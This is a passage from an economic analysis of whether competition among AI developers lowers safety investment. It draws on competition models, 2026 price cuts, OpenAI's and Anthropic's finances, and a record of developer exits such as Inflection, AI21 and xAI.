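A developer can also cut back on safety by testing for less time. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. Suppose a safe product earns 1 per period from the whole market, an unsafe one costs 10 in liability, and there is a 10% chance that both firms' products are unsafe. Testing always finds the flaw, and a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market. If both wait, each expects to earn 0.45. If both release early, each expects 0.40. But a firm that releases early while the other waits expects 0.53 and leaves its rival with 0.27, so both release early. The advantage of releasing first is stronger when the two products are likely to share the same flaws, because a firm with a safe product then gains a lead over a rival whose product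 would also have been safe. If testing is unreliable, each firm may instead wait for the other to try its product on the public, and fewer release early than would be best for their joint profit. The model leaves out price competition, so the firms divide a fixed profit.

Cheaper computing could also raise or lower safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Using 1% more computing for performance raises performance by *β*%, and using 1% more for safety raises safety by *α*%. But each 1% increase in performance also makes the system harder to control, which lowers safety by *θ*%. If a developer buys 1% more computing for both purposes, safety changes by about *α* − *θβ* percent. For identical developers, a higher computing price therefore improves safety only if *θ* > *α*/*β*.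 If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, this threshold is 1. Doubling all computing then lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 16% if *θ* is 1.5, and raises them by 19% if *θ* is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because that developer no longer has to worry about its rivals. A small subsidy may only intensify the race. In their model, developers can't enter or leave the market.

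### What losses would add

None of these models tracks a developer's cash until it runs out, so an analyst has to combine them with the models of exit. How much a firm has to lose links the two sets of models. In the simplest war of attrition, S and U gain nothing on average by staying, so if a disaster destroyed S, its owners would lose only what they could have got by leaving.

Suppose S's owners could sell it for $20 billion. A safety program that removed a 1% yearly risk of ruin would be worth up to $200 million a year to them. A firm that earns a steady $6 billion a year is worth $60 billion at 10% interest, so its owners would pay up to $600 million a year for the same protection. To pay for itself, a $1 billion program would have to remove a yearly risk of 5% at S, but only 1.7% at the profitable firm. A price war can therefore weaken a firm's motive for safety even while investors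 cover every loss. This assumes that the owners care only about money. Owners who value safety for its own sake might keep paying for it, which is what makes S different from U.

The table sets out when competition lowers or raises safety in each model, and whether the model has any prices or exit in it.

| Model | Competition lowers safety when | Competition raises safety, or does less harm, when | Prices or exit |
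|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams mind losing to each other and gain a lot by cutting corners | Capability matters most and each team knows only its own | Neither |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Many small firms share the industry's resources | Few firms compete and each has ample resources | Neither; firms compete to be first |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Profit depends heavily on being ahead, or firms distrust each other | Each firm quickly sees the other stop and trusts it to be rational | Prices in one example; firms stop advancing but keep selling |
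| Tsoy | The provider collects only part of what its safety work is worth | Product firms pay for accidents and win customers by avoiding them | Prices; a provider may leave if rules are too strict |
| Choi and colleagues | The first to release keeps most of the market | Firms wait to learn from each other's releases | No price competition; a firm can withdraw an unsafe product |
| Jensen and colleagues | Computing gets cheaper and performance makes safety much harder | Computing gets cheaper and performance does little harm to safety | Price of computing only; no exit |

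## Reading prices, losses and cash reserves

Low prices alone don't show that AI developers are in a war of attrition. The developers must also lose money by staying in the market and expect to recover it when a rival leaves. Their price lists are public, and Anthropic published its accounts when it listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so much of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

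### The price cuts of 2026

The table lists the releases and price changes that Woolf dates between April and September. Prices are in dollars per million tokens of new input, output and stored text. The last column gives the cost of a hypothetical coding session in which a model rereads 10 million stored tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and writes 50,000. Coding programs send the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so almost all of their tokens are stored text.

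| Date | Release or price change | Input / output / stored | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 / 0.28 / 0.0028 | $0.07 |
| June 26 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | $7.50 |
| June 26 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | $1.50 |
| June 30 | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5, at a temporary price made permanent in August | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | $2.90 |
| July 24 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | $7.25 |
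| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, cut by 80% | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 | $0.30 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, cut for three months | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | $5.80 |
| September 1 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 | $7.00 |
| September 3 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 50 / 1 | $14.50 |
| September 22 | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | $2.90 |
| September 22 | OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 | $0.15 |
| September 22 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 | $3.80 |
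| September 29 | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.10 | $1.90 |

The session became 75% cheaper on OpenAI's Sol models in three months and 48% cheaper on Anthropic's Opus in two. Fable 5.1 has the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but the session costs half as much because Anthropic cut the price of stored text by 75%. An analyst who tracked only input and output prices would miss that cut. Woolf also cites data from Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to many models. By October, Vercel's average cost per token was 43% of the April level, although total spending had risen.

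Google cut prices too. Gemini 4 Argon went on sale on October 13 at one-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's input and output prices, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. That comes to $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol.

Chinese developers were part of the reason for the price cuts. In August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek were winning users from Silicon Valley to Europe as companies tried to reduce their AI bills. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, it published a chart of model quality against cost per task. Woolf points out that at the old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

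China had its own price war two years earlier. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Within weeks ByteDance priced its main model at 0.8 yuan for input, Alibaba cut the input price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two smaller models free. In July DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that his company still made a small profit at its price. He said the large companies had higher costs and were matching DeepSeek's price at a loss.

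### Cheaper production or deeper losses

If Liang was right, DeepSeek and its larger rivals charged similar prices, but only the rivals were losing money to keep competing. Each price cut in 2026 also raises the question of whether the firm is losing money to keep competing.

Lower costs are a more plausible explanation when a price cut comes with a new model, as it did with Opus 5.5. By contrast, Luna was five weeks old when OpenAI cut its price by 80%. Better software can make an existing model cheaper to run, but it is very unlikely to cut costs that much in five weeks, so either the first price included a wide margin or the second is near or below cost. OpenAI's August cut to Sol had an end date, which suggests a promotion, since a developer with lasting savings would not need one.

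Quarterly accounts are a better test. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without that reduction, Anthropic would have broken even.

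Anthropic's adjusted margin, which leaves out stock pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Adding back the $600 million would raise it to about 18%, but that overstates how much the price cuts reduced the margin, because customers would have bought less at the old prices. Anthropic mainly blames the fall on expensive short-term computing. Despite the price cuts, the company still made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, slightly more than in the previous quarter.

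*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss before stock pay rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, while its revenue grew by about half to $10 billion. Its loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, despite the price cuts.

杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, attributes OpenAI's cash outflow mainly to huge computing contracts and hardware development, including its own chip and a consumer device. OpenAI could cancel the device and still sell leading models, so not every dollar it loses is a cost of outlasting Anthropic.

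### Losses that use no cash

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Of that, $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The total loss therefore overstates how quickly Anthropic was spending the $146.6 billion it had available in September, which would last about a year if the whole loss were cash spending.

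Suppose a lender can exchange a $10 billion note for shares now worth $25 billion. The borrower records the extra $15 billion as a loss, although it has paid nothing. This loss grows as the borrower's valuation rises. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the first version of the prospectus, adds that lenders had in effect already converted the notes, so Anthropic shouldn't have to repay them in cash.

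OpenAI's 2025 results are easy to misread in a similar way. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports a loss of about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports a loss of $21 billion. The smaller figure is OpenAI's $34 billion of spending minus its $13 billion of revenue, and the other $17.5 billion arose outside its operations. OpenAI's cash burn that year was only $8 billion.

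If OpenAI had $130 billion, dividing that by these figures would give 3.4, 6.2 or 16 years. Only the 16-year figure is a runway as defined here, and it is out of date because OpenAI now burns cash much faster.

A company's reported loss can also be smaller than its cash burn. When it buys chips or buildings, it pays for them at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts.

### Annualized revenue

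OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, but it expects only $35 billion for all of 2026. Both figures can be correct because companies typically calculate annualized revenue by taking the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day and extending it to twelve months, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI expects almost $13 billion in the fourth quarter, and four such quarters would make $52 billion.

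A company can make its annualized revenue look higher by extrapolating from a strong period. 虎嗅网 points out that OpenAI's figure of $3 billion a year for advertising is extrapolated from Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days in the United States. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's overall figure as subscription income plus a projection of a year's usage from recent data. Annualized revenue is useful for spotting a change of direction, such as OpenAI's two flat months this fall, but an analyst estimating how long a company's cash will last should use money actually received.

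### Money raised and money promised

Reports of Anthropic's share sale give amounts from $81 billion to almost $120 billion, and the figures in Anthropic (2026) explain the difference. The basic offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The banks then bought another 147 million, bringing the total to $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of the shares, leaving Anthropic with $91.6 billion. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies.

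Anthropic therefore received $117.6 billion before fees. Shareholders received only a small part of the reported amount, but if they sold half the shares in an offering, half of the reported amount would go to them and would not extend the company's runway.

The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Some of their money may come back to them when Anthropic buys chips and computing power. Google also competes with Anthropic, but it would lose part of its investment if Anthropic failed, so its low prices are less likely to be predatory, though they could still be.

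Promised spending, by contrast, can make a firm look weaker than it is. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is several times its reserves. But only $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to ABC News, and Anthropic expects customers' payments to cover much of the rest. The commitments become dangerous if revenue stops growing before the bills are due.

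OpenAI's plans are about as large. In February it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and a July presentation gave a figure of $856 billion up to the same year, though the later figure may include more kinds of infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Over a similar period the company's expected cash burn fell, from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so not all of the spending appears in OpenAI's own cash flow.

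OpenAI could run out of cash sooner, without any change in its prices or sales, if its partners ran into trouble or withdrew their help. Oracle, for example, has borrowed heavily to fulfill a computing contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, 虎嗅网 reports. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio data center project that OpenAI will rent. In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* mentioned reports that Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing below the market rate.

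### How long the money would last

Dina (2026) reports operating losses for both OpenAI and Anthropic in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. Forlini's source put OpenAI's reserves at $130 billion. Anthropic's figure in the table is the sum of $117.6 billion from share sales and the $146.6 billion it had in September, which includes an unused credit line.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
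|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | −$45 billion expected for 2026 | +$3.9 billion in the first half, +$2.6 billion in the third quarter |
| Reserves | $130 billion | About $264 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $856 billion planned for 2026–2030 | Most of $895 billion committed |
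| Income from outside AI | Little | Little |

At $45 billion a year, $130 billion would last OpenAI 2.9 years. But its spending accelerated during 2026. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other three, an annual rate of $55 billion. At that rate, $130 billion would last 2.4 years. 杨 says only that OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, and $100 billion would last 1.8 years at the same rate.

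OpenAI expects to burn slightly less in 2027, $40 billion. At that rate, $130 billion would last 3.3 years. The forecast depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion. Together, the two figures imply about $145 billion of cash spending. If revenue reached only $75 billion and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $70 billion and its runway would fall below two years, though it would probably cut spending before that happened.

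Forecasts of this kind can go wrong quickly. In February OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, and in March Axios cited a projection of $14 billion. By December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) had reported the latest figure, $45 billion. At the rate projected in March, $130 billion would have lasted about nine years.

OpenAI is also finding it harder to raise more money. According to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), it first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, then reduced its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and has secured about $11 billion. Even the full $20 billion would cover little more than five months of cash burn at this year's rate. If the July forecast holds and $45 billion of the $278 billion falls in 2026, OpenAI will need about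 $100 billion beyond its present reserves by the end of 2030.

Anthropic has no runway to calculate while its cash flow is positive, so a stress test is more informative. If its revenue stopped growing and new computing contracts added $40 billion a year to its costs, it would burn roughly $30 billion a year, and its reserves would last almost nine years. If it burned as much as OpenAI, its reserves would last almost six years. Both estimates are somewhat generous because they count the credit line as reserves, and Anthropic would have to repay anything it borrowed.

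### Developers with other income

Runway is a less useful measure for developers owned by larger companies, because the parent can cover their losses. The figures below come from the 2025 results of Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, xAI documents that Bloomberg reported on in January 2026, and the prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong that month. They are older than those for OpenAI and Anthropic and show scale rather than current performance.

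| Developer | Revenue | Result | Other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (all of Alphabet) | $403 billion in 2025 | $129 billion operating profit | Advertising and cloud services |
| Meta (whole company) | $201 billion in 2025 | $83 billion operating profit | Advertising |
| xAI, before SpaceX bought it | $0.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 | $1.5 billion net loss | Now SpaceX's rockets and satellites |
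| Zhipu | About $43 million in 2024 | About $410 million net loss | Little |
| MiniMax | About $31 million in 2024 | About $465 million net loss | Little |

Neither Alphabet nor Meta reports the profit or loss on its AI models separately, so an outsider can't tell how much advertising revenue goes into subsidizing them. Their operating profits also leave out most of what they spend on data centers in a given year, so either company could report a large profit while spending more cash than it takes in. The subsidy can last only as long as shareholders and managers are willing to pay it, and the companies' accounts don't show how long that is.

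xAI burned about $7.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025. On its own, it would have needed constant new funding to continue at that rate. As part of SpaceX, it can stay in the market for as long as its owner chooses. Zhipu and MiniMax have no such parent, but they also lose far less. A single quarter of OpenAI's operating losses would have paid for both companies' 2024 losses about fifteen times over.

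### What the figures do to the selection claim

The price war is real, but the evidence for a war of attrition is weak. Anthropic isn't burning cash, so it isn't paying to wait for OpenAI to leave. OpenAI is burning a great deal, but its forecast relies on revenue tripling within a year, which suggests it is betting on growth more than on a rival's exit. New competitors also keep arriving. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December, and each new entrant reduces the gain from outlasting OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic's computing bills turned its cash flow negative while OpenAI was still losing money, because both firms would then be paying to stay in the market.

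The evidence supports the selection claim less well. Anthropic is the developer best known for safety, and it has about twice OpenAI's reserves and a small fraction of OpenAI's losses. If safety costs determined which firms ran short of money, we would expect the opposite.

If OpenAI canceled a safety program that cost $1 billion a year, its annual cash burn would fall from $45 billion to $44 billion, and its money would last about 24 days longer. Such a program would cost $250 million a quarter, whereas OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $12.9 billion larger than Anthropic's. Differences in computing, products and sales affect losses far more than a safety tax of that size.

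None of this shows that safety made Anthropic richer. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which spend heavily on its coding tools, and OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, disappointed customers. It took 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in the week to December 3, according to 虎嗅网. GPT-6 Astra had reached 23.9% in September, when it had been out for the same length of time. The two companies could have ended up in these positions even if their safety costs were the same.

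The comparison also depends on when it is made. In the third quarter both companies' revenue grew by about half, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 and went public before OpenAI could. Investors considering OpenAI could now compare it with a listed rival that had more revenue and much smaller losses.

OpenAI is also a poor stand-in for firm U. It disclosed in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to do safety research, and that it had lost ground to competitors as a result. Comparing two firms that both invest in safety can't isolate the effect of that investment, and one pair is far fewer than the 200 or more contests a statistical test might need. The figures count against the strongest version of the claim, in which a developer known for safety should already be running out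 of money.

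## Reading exits, takeovers and mergers

Anthropic and OpenAI are both still competing, so comparing them can't show which kind of developer tends to leave. Between March 2024 and May 2026, at least seven smaller developers stopped trying to build leading models. Only one of them, Inflection AI, is known for making safety part of its purpose, and it probably left because it couldn't win enough users.

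### Which events count

A developer can leave the contest in four ways:

- It closes.
- A richer company hires most of its team and pays a fee to license its technology. The old company usually carries on in another business.
- It merges with another company, or another company buys it.
- It retreats, which means that it stops building leading models but keeps selling something else.

An event counts as an exit if it leaves one fewer independent team trying to build leading models. Closures and retreats by such teams always count. A merger between two developers counts only if one of them stops trying to build leading models. If a company without leading models buys a developer and keeps it going, the takeover doesn't count, because the number of rivals stays the same.

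Hiring deals are harder to classify because no company changes hands. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had to decide whether Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team was a merger. It reasoned in its *Summary of phase 1 decision* that models soon become obsolete without further development, so the team is the core of a business that builds them. On that reasoning, hiring the team can amount to a merger even if the buyer takes nothing else.

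A record of exits should leave out companies that mainly build products on top of models. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf and hire its chief executive, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. The deal resembled Microsoft's, but Windsurf mainly sold a coding tool.

A developer that falls behind hasn't exited either. Axios reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed its own revenue and user targets a few months earlier, yet its newest model was back among the top performers. An analyst can record a retreat when the developer announces it, or after a fixed period without a competitive model, such as 18 months.

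### Inflection AI, which promised safety first

Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan started Inflection in 2022 and released a chatbot called Pi the next year. At the launch, they wrote in *An Inflection point* (2023) that a "safety-first approach matters more than ever", and gave this as their reason for making Inflection a public benefit corporation, an American type of company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Inflection's stated purpose included human well-being and the common good but didn't mention safety by name.

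Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) was more specific. A model that failed the company's safety tests could not launch. The safety team didn't answer to the product team and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Inflection also brought in outside experts to look for dangerous behavior, monitored use around the clock and ran a small program for security researchers to find flaws. But the policy includes no budget and no example of a delayed launch, so it is weaker evidence of a safety tax than a refused contract would be.

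In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. It agreed to pay about $650 million, largely for a license to Inflection's software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* adds that some investors would get back 1.5 times their investment. Inflection had announced a $1.3 billion funding round nine months earlier, so it probably did not leave because it had run out of money. The exit better fits Georgiadis and colleagues' model, in which a firm with a good offer from a buyer may leave first.

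The CMA's evidence suggests that Inflection left because demand was weak. Pi was about as capable as many rival chatbots, but Inflection had a very small share of UK chatbot visits and couldn't sustain its growth. None of the potential business customers the CMA heard from found anything that made Inflection's models more attractive than established alternatives. Safety costs were probably small. If ten of the 70 employees had worked on safety at $1 million each, they would have cost $10 million a year, less than 1% of the money Inflection raised in 2023.

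Rivals also gained little when Inflection left. The CMA cleared the deal because it found that rivals hadn't regarded Inflection as a serious competitive threat. They therefore had no reason to bear heavy losses to outlast it.

Inflection still exists, and its new chief executive, Sean White, told Tech Brew (2025) that being a public benefit corporation helped the company keep offering Pi for free. It is less clear what happened to the safety program. The safety staff may have gone to Microsoft with almost everyone else, but Microsoft had no obligation to adopt Inflection's rule that the safety team could stop a launch. An analyst should therefore record what happened to a developer's safety staff separately from what happened to its safety rules.

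### AI21, which ran out of backers

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer founded in 2017, looks more like a firm that lost a war of attrition. It raised $200 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* reported that AI21's last completed fundraising was in November 2023, although many people had believed that it raised another $300 million from Google and Nvidia in 2025.

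AI21's annual revenue stayed below $50 million for several years, according to industry estimates in Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*. Two similar developers, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, reached annualized revenue of about $400 million and $200 million respectively. AI21's owners tried to sell the company for $2 billion to $3 billion, but buyers wouldn't pay that much.

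On May 18, 2026, AI21 cut its staff from about 180 to 70 and stopped selling its own models. It had concluded that selling models alone didn't bring in enough dependable revenue, according to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*. It kept one product, Maestro, which helps companies choose the best combination of models and tools.

It isn't clear whether AI21 only retreated. Calcalist's sources said that Nebius, a cloud computing company, was paying tens of millions of dollars to take on much of AI21's engineering team. AI21 denied that it had sold itself and called the deal a commercial partnership. Either way, there is one fewer developer, so the event counts once.

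AI21 advertised reliability and fewer false answers, but customers want both for their own sake, so the advertising alone doesn't make AI21 a heavy spender on safety.

### xAI, which changed owners and kept competing

On February 2, 2026, Elon Musk announced that his rocket company, SpaceX, would merge with xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue. According to Stocktwits' *SpaceXAI Takes Off*, Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company.

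A list of companies would show xAI's merger with SpaceX as an exit, but Musk's team still builds leading models and now has more money behind it. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) predicted that the merger would make it a stronger rival. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX also spent $7.7 billion on AI equipment and buildings in that quarter, and its cash fell from $24.8 billion to $15.9 billion.

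xAI's safety record before the merger is disputed. The company had published a policy for managing severe risks, but one former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left about a week after the merger announcement. By mid-March, nine of Musk's 11 co-founders had gone, according to Fortune (2026). An analyst who believed the former employee and wrongly counted the merger as an exit would see a careless developer leaving the market.

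### The exit table

A developer can leave the market well before the deal that seems to mark its exit. The German developer Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere in April 2026, but according to The Logic it had left the business of building large general-purpose models in mid-2024, so its exit should be dated to 2024. Its shareholders will reportedly get 10% of the merged company, or about $2 billion at The Decoder's valuation of about $20 billion. A developer that leaves early can evidently still do well, which reduces the gain from staying.

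Governments may also keep some developers in business. Fortune (2026) describes the merger as part of a wider effort by countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan to have AI that doesn't depend on the United States or China.

| Developer | Date and form | Money at the time | Safety work before | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024, team hired by Microsoft | $1.3 billion round nine months earlier | Safety team that could delay launches | Most staff went to Microsoft; fate of the rules unknown |
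| Adept | June 2024, team hired by Amazon | Had raised over $400 million | Little known | Unknown |
| Aleph Alpha | Mid-2024, retreat | Not public | Tools for testing customers' models | Joining Cohere |
| Character.AI | August 2024, founders hired by Google | About $2.7 billion reportedly paid by Google | Filters on its chatbots | Company later barred minors from open-ended chats |
| 01.AI | Early 2025, retreat | Not public | Little known | No policy on severe risks found |
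| Baichuan | 2025, retreat to medical AI | Not public | Little known | Unknown |
| AI21 | May 2026, retreat | No new funding since 2023 | Reliability for customers | Continues in Maestro |
| xAI (not counted) | February 2026, merger with SpaceX | Billions in debt | Published policy; former staff dispute its effect | Head of safety left |

Stability AI, a British maker of image models, isn't in the table because new investors rescued it in 2024 and it stayed in the same business. Amazon is a borderline case. In 2026 it closed its AGI Lab, a team it had set up around 18 months earlier to work toward human-level AI, and The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* described this as a retreat from the race. But Amazon released a new model in December, so it hasn't clearly left. The lab's first head was David Luan, a co-founder of Adept, so Adept's team arguably went through two exits.

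All seven exits happened before OpenAI and Anthropic began their price cuts in the summer of 2026, so those cuts can't have caused them. China's price war of May 2024 may have contributed to the retreats of 01.AI and Baichuan. The seven firms were much smaller than today's leaders. This fits Beraja and Buera's model, in which most firms that leave never reached a large scale.

### Did careful developers leave more often?

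Suppose a market has 12 developers, four of which spend heavily on safety, and five developers leave. If safety has no effect on who leaves, every group of five is equally likely. There are 792 possible groups, and eight of them include all four high spenders, so the chance of losing all four is 8/792, or about 1%.

| High spenders among the five exits | Possible groups | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 7% |
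| 1 | 280 | 35% |
| 2 | 336 | 42% |
| 3 | 112 | 14% |
| 4 | 8 | 1% |

Losing at least three of the four would happen 15% of the time by chance, which is too often to support a claim of selection. Only the loss of all four would be strong evidence of it.

Strong selection could also go unnoticed. If safety spending tripled a developer's odds of leaving, all four high spenders would be among the five exits only 9% of the time, and at least three would be among them 48% of the time. An analyst who saw at least three should suspect selection somewhat more, because that result is about three times as likely under strong selection as under none.

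Of the seven real exits, only Inflection's involved a developer with a detailed safety program that limited its own launches. If a third of all developers were like that, we would expect two or three among seven exits, but one or none would happen by chance 26% of the time. If Adept and Baichuan also had large safety programs, the count would rise to three, and three or more would happen by chance 43% of the time. We therefore see no sign of selection against safety in the seven exits, but we can't rule it out.

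### The error of studying survivors

Comparing exit rates requires a list of the developers that stayed as well as those that left. An analyst should start from a fixed date, list every developer then in the market, and classify each by what it had spent, delayed or refused for the sake of safety up to that date. The analyst should add later entrants when they start. The exit rate for each group is the number of exits divided by the total years its members spent in the market. For example, three exits over a total of 30 years give a rate of 10% a year.

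AI companies that signed the safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 20 signers, of which 12 had published a framework and 8 had not. Inflection and 01.AI, the only two signers among the seven exits, were both among the 8 without one. If exits were random, both would fall in that group 15% of the time.

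Developers that stay in the market have more time and more reason to publish a safety framework, so finding more frameworks among the survivors doesn't show that careful developers survive better. Inflection had lost its team two months before the summit and no longer had a leading model that needed a framework. It would count as careful under its 2023 policy and as careless under METR's list, although all that changed in between was that it left the contest.

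Another flaw in the list is that the British government added companies to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) after the summit. Those companies had to survive long enough to join, so their years before joining can't count as years in which they might have exited.

Grading the frameworks gives more detail than a yes or no. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those of 12 developers and found a median of 18%. A developer that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%. However, these scores measure written promises, which the evaluation found vague, and in xAI's case the document and the accounts of former staff differ widely.

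### New developers that replace those that leave

Selection can make careful developers leave more often without making them rarer, if enough new ones enter. Suppose careful developers leave at 12% a year and others at 8%, and one new developer enters each year. In the long run, the number of each kind equals its yearly entries divided by its exit rate. If a third of entrants are careful, there will be 0.33/0.12, or 2.8, careful developers and 0.67/0.08, or 8.3, others, so careful developers will make up 25% of all developers. For their share to stay at a third, about 43% of entrants would have to be careful.

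Anthropic began when a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which said it would build only a safe superintelligent system and would shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. Exits and mergers can also fund new companies. According to The Decoder, several people who left xAI used money from the SpaceX merger to start companies, though they didn't necessarily make safety a priority.

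One of the newest entrants is Discovery Loop, whose founder, Jeff Dean, was Google's chief scientist. It has raised $1.2 billion to speed up scientific research with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. It is a public benefit corporation, as Inflection was, but that alone doesn't show that it is careful.

Counting firms also overstates how well an entrant replaces a leader. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's reserves. If Anthropic left and a careful start-up of that size entered, the number of careful developers would stay the same, but far fewer people would use a careful developer's models. A regulator should therefore weight each entry and exit by the developer's share of use or computing power.

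## Checking whether surviving developers cut safety instead

A developer can cut its safety work and stay in the market, so a list of exits won't reveal the cut. To find it, an analyst has to compare the developer's safety work before and after it came under pressure from rivals, and then ask why the work changed.

### What to compare

| Measure | Sign of a cut | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitments | A firm promise becomes optional or depends on rivals | The old promise may never have cost anything |
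| Testing time | Fewer days between finishing a model and releasing it | Automated tests can cover more in a day |
| Staff and computing | Smaller budgets | Rapid growth can shrink safety's share while spending rises |
| Filters | Weaker screening, especially on cheap models | Better filters can cost less |
| Refusals | The developer accepts uses it once turned away | Governments may have pressed for the change |
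| Disclosures | Later or thinner reports on new models | Lawyers may trim the text before a share sale |

Suppose firm S raises its sales from $20 billion to $30 billion and its safety budget from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Its safety spending rises by $200 million but falls from 5% of sales to 4%. An analyst should report both the dollar amount and the share of sales.

In November 2026, a group said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). If that means Anthropic is producing twice as many models, a safety team of the same size has half as long to test each one.

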